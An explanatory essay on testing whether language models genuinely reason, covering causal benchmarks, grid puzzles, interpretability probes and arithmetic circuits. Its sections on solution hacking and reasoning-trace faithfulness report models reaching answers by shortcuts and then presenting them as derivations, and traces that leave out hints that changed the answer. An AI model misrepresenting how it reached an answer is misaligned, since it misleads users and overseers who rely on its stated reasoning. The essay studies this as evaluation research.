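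These changes are too large and consistent to be random variation, so they are good evidence that GPT-5.2 wasn't carrying out a stable calculation on those questions. But GPT-5.2 answered 75% of questions of this type correctly when it answered at once and 99% after reasoning, so questions that it gets wrong 92 times out of 100 must be rare when it reasons first. The calculation involves taking a weighted average, which is hard to do without writing anything down. Failures of this kind may therefore be weak evidence of what the model does when it can work through the problem.

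### A second causal test

If the models had learned only CLadder's patterns, they should do badly on a causal test from another source. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a set of 1,200 questions about chains of made-up events, half of which have the answer "yes". Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, give this example, in slightly different words:

- Nuv leads to Splee, Blen and Druk.
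- If Druk does not happen, Plog does, and Plog leads to Skrim.
- Zimb happens if there is either Skrim or Druk.
- Zimb leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox.

The question is whether Wrox would still happen without Nuv and Splee. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A model using the rule that removing a cause always removes its effects would output "no". Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours.

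When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest scored 79.1%, so models that scored above 90% on CLadder did worse than a classifier with no causal knowledge.

The forest may have used the length of the question and whether it contains "or" to pick out many of the "yes" questions. In a chain where each event simply causes the next, removing the first event removes the last, so the answer is no. A "yes" usually requires a rule containing "not" or "or". This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for why similar features failed on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. Whatever the cause, a model can score 79% on this test using surface features, so the test is not a clean check on another test's surface features.

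The result also counts against the idea that leading models learned CLadder's patterns. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions, the models' CounterBench scores rose from around 50% to between 59% and 72%. If the leading models had learned the same patterns from CLadder data, they should also have scored above chance, but they did not. They might have learned different patterns, but then the forest and the fine-tuned models are poor guides to those patterns.

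Other researchers have got much higher scores from the same models. Wang and colleagues tested six leading models on CounterBench in 2026 and found scores between 77% and 86%, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Chance-level performance is therefore not a fixed property of GPT-5.5. The way a tester asks for the answer can make a large difference, as Chen, Singh and colleagues had already found with GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

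| Instructions to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 52.8% |
| Work through a general procedure for causal questions | 75.8% |
| Follow the researchers' own procedure, with a check at the end | 89.4% |

Without such instructions, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees a score of 50%. The newer models may have done something similar when asked for one word, though that would be surprising for the two that could reason before answering. Counting the models' "yes" and "no" answers would show whether they did.

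### Evidence that models can learn causal reasoning

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, give a more favourable view. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 14 billion parameters on 3,500 causal questions. On CaLM, a related test, the model scored 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. The questions ask for a probability to four decimal places as well as a yes or no, so knowing which of two numbers is larger isn't enough.

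They also ran several of the controls that CLadder lacks. On a set of questions that all require adjusting for confounders, the trained model scored 86.5%, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, scored 40.7%. When they added irrelevant facts to the questions, the trained model still scored 92.0%.

In another control, they removed the sentence naming the quantity to calculate. Models trained by reinforcement learning lost about 3 points on average. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions lost 31, which suggests that it had been using the sentence as a cue. The training method can therefore affect whether a model learns a cue or something more general. Clarke and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models only to produce the right yes or no, so it is risky to infer from those models what the leading models learned.

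The last control removed two facts that the calculation needed and told the model to say when it lacked information. The trained model said so 86.5% of the time, but every question in this set was missing facts, so a model that always said so would have scored 100%. A mix of complete and incomplete questions would be a better test. The training and test questions also came from generators with the same design, and the researchers did not report how well a simple classifier would do.

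A program by He and colleagues checks whether the formula a model writes before answering a CLadder question is equivalent to the correct one under the rules of causal inference. For Mistral-7B, a small older model, 58% of the formulas matched the expected text, but 94% were equivalent to the correct formula. Most of the equivalences the program found were between a formula about an intervention and one about observed probabilities. This supports the view that comparing observed groups is often the right method in CLadder.

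A correct formula does not guarantee a correct answer. In this study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a valid formula 90% of the time after seeing two worked examples. Clarke and colleagues gave the same model no examples, and it answered only 56% of their CLadder questions correctly. The different instructions may explain part of the gap, but the model may also choose valid formulas that it can't reliably evaluate.

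### What would settle the case

Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to build a generator so realistic that every pattern in its data also holds in the real world, though they doubt that anyone can do this without using real systems to produce the data. The second is to keep the generator and its questions private, as the organisers of some causal inference competitions have done. If neither is possible, researchers should always compare a language model with a simpler model trained on the public data.

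The comparison with a simple model takes little effort, so there is little reason to omit it. It gives a harder baseline than chance, since 85% on CLadder looks impressive next to 50% but not next to the forest's 87%. It can't show how a model gets its answers, though. A model may reason correctly and still score below the forest because of arithmetic mistakes, or score above it by using better shortcuts.

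A more decisive experiment would keep the numbers the same and change only the causal graph. Suppose a question gives these recovery rates for patients who did and did not take a drug:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 70% | 80% |
| High blood pressure | 20% | 30% |
| All patients | 60% | 40% |

The totals differ so much because 80% of the patients who didn't take the drug have normal blood pressure, compared with 20% of those who did. In one version of the question, blood pressure affects who takes the drug. It is then a confounder, so the right comparison is between patients with the same blood pressure, and the drug raises recovery by 10 points. In the other version, the drug changes blood pressure. That change is part of the drug's effect, so the right comparison is between all patients who took the drug and all who didn't, and the drug lowers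 recovery by 20 points.

As with the paired photographs, a model that ignores the graph will get exactly one of the two versions right. Testers could use nonsense names, so that medical knowledge can't help, and run each model both with and without reasoning. They could also include versions with a number missing and allow the answer "can't tell". If a model gets both versions right across many pairs, it must be using the graph. But it might have learned a separate rule for each of these two arrangements, so some pairs should use larger graphs that don't appear in CLadder.

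## Judging the method as well as the answer

CLadder uses yes-or-no questions, and a one-word answer reveals very little about how the model reached it. School examiners deal with the same problem by asking pupils to show their working. They can then withhold credit from a lucky guess and give some to a pupil who chose the right method but made an arithmetic mistake.

Language models readily write out their working, but a marker has to check whether the stated method is the one the test was meant to require. The marker also has to check whether the model actually used that method, or found the answer some other way and added a plausible justification.

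### Grid puzzles with stated rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first question using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles modelled on ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 480 items cover 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles for each idea and three test grids for each puzzle.

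Three models from 2025 were tested: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids as images or as text in which a digit represented each colour, and had to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. The human data come from an earlier study, in which online participants saw images and explained the rules behind their correct answers.

The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the worked examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. The table gives rules for one puzzle, slightly reworded. The designers' rule was to remove the top and bottom objects.

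| Class | Solver | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object |
| Unintended | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by the number of their colour, and remove the first two |
| Incorrect | o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size |

Gemini's rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong test grid. An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the correct answer.

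The next table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The text figures in the third column combine percentages that Beger and colleagues give separately for right and wrong grids.

| Solver and format | Right grid | Intended rule, all items | Intended rule, right grids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% | 80.3% |
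| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% | 72.4% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 78.6% |
| People, images | 73.0% | not known | 74.0% |

With text, o3 beat people on accuracy and led Claude by 21 points, but it stated the intended rule no more often than Claude. Some of Claude's grids counted as wrong only because of their format. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, often because they misjudged the grid's size or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Without Python, they got only 4–6% of the grids right. Judging by the rules the models stated, accuracy therefore overstated how well o3 and Gemini could abstract from text and understated how well all three could abstract from images.

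The comparison with people is less secure. About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against 27% for o3 working from text. But for another 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules the researchers could classify were the intended ones, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

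A model's rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When each model tried 48 of the items three times, its three rules fell into the same class on only slightly more than half of those items. An unintended rule on one attempt is therefore poor evidence that the model can't find the intended one.

### Whether an unintended rule is spurious

Beger and colleagues say they do not regard unintended rules as incorrect. Two or three examples never determine a single rule, and the designers relied on solvers to prefer simple rules about objects and their positions. A model that reads digits has different information. People given the same digits might find the same odd patterns, though nobody has tested this.

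The class also mixes rules of very different quality. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn magenta cells black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is close to a mathematical definition of being outside, so this rule should work on many new grids. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That works on every test grid for that puzzle, because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below, but it would fail on a similar puzzle if the bottom shape, even partly hidden, filled more of its rectangle than the others did.

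Rules based on the digits that stand for colours are the easiest to call spurious. If a tester changes which digit stands for which colour, a person looking at the colours sees the same kind of puzzle, but a rule that picks the largest digit now picks a different object. Swapping the digits would therefore be a good control experiment. Beger and colleagues report preliminary tests on ARC and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, which suggest that models depend too much on the usual digits.

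### More grids and other uses of the same rule

A rule that only happens to fit should fail when the solver applies it to more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas, each with ten test grids. They gave the puzzles as text to models with downloadable weights. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

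If the model always had either a working rule or no rule, those last two figures would be about the same. The gap could come from rules that work on only some grids, but errors in copying large grids would also produce it, and Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' rules. The puzzles were probably sound, since the researchers checked them by hand and, for 69% of them, at least one model solved all ten grids.

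Another approach is to test whether a model can use the rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether a model can write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. Five leading models from early 2026 solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public ARC puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of them.

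Some of that drop comes from combining the tests, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. No group of people took the five tests, so nobody knows how large a drop to expect from someone who understands the rule. The researchers also found that when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with its own program 21% of the time. A wrong answer should nearly always disagree with a correct program, so this result mostly shows that the models made mistakes in applying the rule, although the researchers describe it as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly.

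### Correct answers without a derivation

In mathematics and science, the usual concern is that a model has found the answer by trial and error. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They define a hack as a solution that gets the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the ability the problem is meant to test with a shortcut experts would not accept. Examples include searching numerically for a value, extending a pattern from a few cases, and recalling a likely answer and checking only that it fits.

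They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution was a hack, without seeing the reference answer. Ren and colleagues then adjusted each model's score:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

Claude Opus 4.7 got 42.0% of the problems right, and the panel classed 21.2% of those correct solutions as hacks. Its adjusted accuracy is 0.420 × (1 − 0.212), or 33.1%.

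| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third in this group. Gemini's position may be partly due to the voting rules. Most solutions counted as hacks if two of the three judges voted that way, but Gemini was one of the judges and could not vote on its own solutions, so those counted as hacks only if both other judges agreed.

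Hacks became more common as the problems got harder. Among solutions from the strongest version of each model family, the panel flagged 2.2% on textbook problems, 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how much of a model's score came from hacks.

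### How reliable the judge is

To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had people with doctorates in the relevant subjects label 300 solutions. The experts classed 35% as hacks. The panel flagged only 61% of those, along with 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean.

Many misses happened because a judge has to redo the work to notice that a step is empty. In one solution, a model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

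Ren and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms. Whether that holds for other sets of solutions depends on how common hacks are. If only 10% of solutions were hacks, a judge with the same error rates would flag 61% of the hacks and 17% of the rest, or about 21% of all solutions, which is twice the true figure. The false-alarm rate must vary, since the panel flagged hardly any solutions to textbook problems. But for a model such as Kimi-K3, with about 12% of its solutions flagged overall, it isn't safe to assume that the true figure is higher.

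### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding hacks. In their strictest instruction, they told the model to name the method the problem was designed to test, derive the answer by that method, and label each key step as derived or guessed. If it couldn't, it had to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. They tested three models on 336 hard problems.

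| | Ordinary instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Solutions flagged as hacks | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Problems the model declined to solve | 0% | 22.5% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 34.7% | 31.3% |

Adjusted accuracy fell slightly under the ban, when it should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they were reaching by shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected real ability. The small fall also suggests that the models gave up on some problems they could have solved properly. On competition mathematics, a milder instruction raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so in some cases the models could have derived the answer but took the shortcut anyway. A model might also respond to the ban by presenting a guess as a derivation, which would reduce the number of flagged solutions without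 changing how the model found the answer.

### When search is a legitimate method

Ren and colleagues accept that the same technique can be a hack in one problem and a sound method in another. For example, testing every possible case is a proof if the solver shows that no case is missing. In their contrasting example, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

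One of Ren and colleagues' main examples of a hack looks more like a legitimate search. The problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must be close to it. It then tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this only shows the candidate matches the product. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes that match the product must be the answer. The sixth root also reduced an enormous search to a few dozen numbers, and it is hard to think of a more insightful derivation the problem could have been testing.

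A search therefore justifies an answer if it rules out the alternatives, either by covering every case or because only one answer can pass the check. It may still be the wrong method for a particular test. A pupil who solves a quadratic equation by trying whole numbers until two of them work has certainly found both roots, but the examiner has not learned whether the pupil can use the quadratic formula.

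### Deleting steps from the working

All of this concerns the method that a model writes down. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, which is reassuring, but a model could also produce a grid first and then write a rule to fit it. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three properties, any one of which a trace can have without the others: the trace is enough to give the answer, the answer depends on the trace, and the trace includes everything in the prompt that mattered.

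In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from models' working and recorded how often the answer changed. They also tested whether each sentence alone was enough to recover the answer. The table shows their results on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems described earlier.

| Model | Answer changes when one sentence goes | One sentence is enough |
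|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that the exceptions are models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. In the problem about James's letters, the working might be 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 52 = 624. Deleting the first step makes no difference to the answer because the second step already contains its result, but the model may have relied on the first step when writing the solution. A strong model can also do a missing step of school arithmetic without writing it down.

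Kimi-K2.5's results show how misleading the test can be. The model got 2% of the problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could write out its working, so the working clearly mattered, even though almost no single sentence of it did. Basu and Chakraborty recognise this and put the model in a separate category, "scaffolding".

A high score on the deletion test isn't always a good sign either. MiniMax-M2.5 correctly classed the film review "very, very slow" as negative, but switched to positive when one of several sentences about the review was deleted. The same researchers found that repetition explains part of the pattern. Deleting a sentence changed three models' answers 3–18% of the time for made-up reviews that contained a single clue, and 28–35% of the time for reviews that pointed both ways, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story".

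### Altering steps

Researchers can also replace a step with a wrong one. If the final answer changes, the model seems to have been using that step. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in this method. Worked solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed that final sentence, the same errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

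Garcia then gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the correct answer. A 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter one did so only about 1% of the time. The flaw may therefore matter little for the largest models. Garcia still recommends checking how well a model does with the question alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and altering every part of it. As another precaution, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts off everything after the altered step so that later sentences can't restate the original result.

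Changing a single reasoning step often has little effect on accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that replacing one selected kind of step with text from a different problem lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Replacing a randomly chosen step lowered it by about 2 points. The exception was a formal logic test in which each step depends closely on the others. On that test, replacing the selected steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

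An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the altered step, because it may have detected the error and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty working. Models, especially the larger ones, still sometimes reached the right answer, so they must have read the working closely enough to correct it.

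### Planting a hint

Another test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. The tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example by writing that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the tester looks for any mention of the hint in the trace.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites earlier research that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend partly on how the responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

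A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that users see. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a summary, which leaves out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the cases that the trace would reveal.

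*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a reasoning trace that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer, yet many of these traces passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, replacing the whole trace with three dots often changed the answer, so the model had been using the trace. They also found that an unmentioned hint could change the answer by changing the reasoning the model wrote.

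They also generated many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and one kind of hint, there was about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it. But a model would reach 90% in 16 independent attempts even if it mentioned the hint in just 13% of its traces, and a person checking an answer normally sees only one. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra traces made almost no difference.

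### What a trace can prove

If a trace mentions a hint, the model has registered it but may not have relied on it. Leaving the hint out is only weak evidence that it had no effect, given how often these models omitted a hint that had changed their answer. The same applies to cues that nobody planted. A trace that shows the model counting words or guessing from the answer options reveals a shortcut, but a textbook derivation does not rule one out, and evidence from inside the model can contradict the method given in the trace.

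How much this matters depends on what the trace is for. If the task is to prove a theorem, the written proof is the result, and it is valid if every step follows, however the model arrived at it. If the trace is meant to help predict how the model will do on other problems, the tester needs to know both that the derivation is valid and that the model would use the same method next time. Beger and colleagues' repeated trials suggest that it often might not.

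## Looking inside the model

A model that answers "95" to 36 + 59 may have carried digits, made an estimate and corrected it, or remembered the sum, and its written working may not show which. Researchers with access to the model can also look for evidence inside it. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a series of layers that each change the numbers. Two methods that give the same answer will usually produce different activations, so researchers may be able to use them to distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

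### Reading a quantity from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. They usually proceed in four steps:

1. Choose the quantity, such as the answer to a sum.
2. Run the model on many inputs and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text.
3. Train the classifier to predict the quantity from the activations for some of those inputs.
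4. Test it on the other inputs, then repeat the process for other layers and positions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) probed Meta's Llama3-8B on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The probes, which had 1,000 possible answers to choose from, were accurate only at the last position in the problem and only from about halfway through the model's layers, so the model probably works out the answer there.

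A probe can also be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task. Suppose it is trained to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. If the activations only identify the word, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A language model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated:

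selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The table shows two of their probes, which read activations from an early language model called ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are almost equally accurate, but the second probe can learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

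Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control, which makes the control unnaturally simple. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, since they can help if they make it easy to tell words apart.

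A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would restore the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. In the main experiments, all 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they were using information other than position.

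### Changing a state

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property, but the model may not use that information. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though this information doesn't help anyone find a street.

To find out whether a model uses an internal representation, researchers change it and see what happens to the answer. They often run the model on two prompts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and let the second run continue. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing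 California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had memorised "Austin" as the answer to that question, this swap should not have produced Sacramento. That answer is stronger evidence than an arbitrary wrong one, because damaging almost any important part of a model can make it fail, but few explanations would lead us to expect the capital of California.

A pattern that researchers can read in a model's activations can mislead them about how the model reaches its answers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier research had found that models' activations arrange the months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving around that circle. It might instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

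Moving round the circle of months and adding the numbers both lead to February, so Feucht and colleagues copied the activations that carried the result into a plain addition problem. If the model had moved round the circle, there would be no 14 to copy. In over 60% of trials the model gave the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. When activations from "6 + 8 =" were copied into a month question, the model answered "February". The model does represent the months as a circle, but at the position where it answers, probes could reliably find the circle only several layers after the model had computed the sum.

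When the model gave the wrong month, for example when asked which month is twenty months after October, the same swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### A network that adds on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a learned method for arithmetic. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

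An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how the method works. Eight o'clock is 240° round the dial and six o'clock is 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a 12-hour dial its neighbours score 0.87. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from several dials on which the hand moves at different speeds. If each hour moves the hand by 30° on one dial and 150° on a second, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The trained network used five dials.

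Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the simple trigonometric formulas that best fitted them, and accuracy did not change.

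The network learned the clock method well before its accuracy on new pairs improved. Accuracy rose only when training had removed most of the memorised answers, so someone who tested the network shortly before then would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

### Many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary training text, and their method looks less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of these models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers for a given operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely.

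A single rule like this can't determine an answer, but several together can. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that implemented one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and usually fell less on other problems. A complete collapse would have been surprising, because other rules also support each answer. They used only problems the model had originally solved, with numbers small enough to be single tokens.

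Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing sums without writing out the steps. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the mismatch isn't direct evidence about reasoning traces.

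### Whether a set of rules is a competence

If "genuine" means succeeding across the whole range of problems, a set of rules that always gives the right answer is a genuine competence, however untidy. The school method of addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it includes carrying, a step that can be repeated for numbers of any length. Rules about particular ranges of three-digit results don't help with ten-digit numbers.

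Llama3-8B still made mistakes on small numbers, so its rules were not fully reliable even within their own range. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had expected to find that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong.

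Testing also has a hard time establishing that a set of rules covers every case. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier small network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last column passes through all the others. Only about one random pair in 22,000 has such a carry, so a test of 1,000 random sums has about a 4% chance of including one. Researchers who understand the network's method can predict where it will fail and test those cases directly.

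Rules that work across several question formats are better evidence of competence than rules tied to one format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that three small Llama models used a shared core of neurons for calculations written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

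Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that failures come from the state of that mechanism. The shared mechanism is well supported, but their explanation of the failures is less secure. Probes could already decode the answer from the layers involved, so the copied activity may have supplied the answer itself, which would correct an error regardless of its cause.

### More than one account of the same sums

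*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that large language models also use the clock method, with numbers arranged along a helix. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that such circular patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 8 could implement a narrow rule about last digits or belong to a group of neurons that acts as a dial with ten positions. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that form such groups, and each group computes the sum on a dial of a different size.

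Interventions don't always settle such questions. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses them to compare several explanations, but notes that its methods can't uniquely identify a model's algorithm. It adds that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in the same model.

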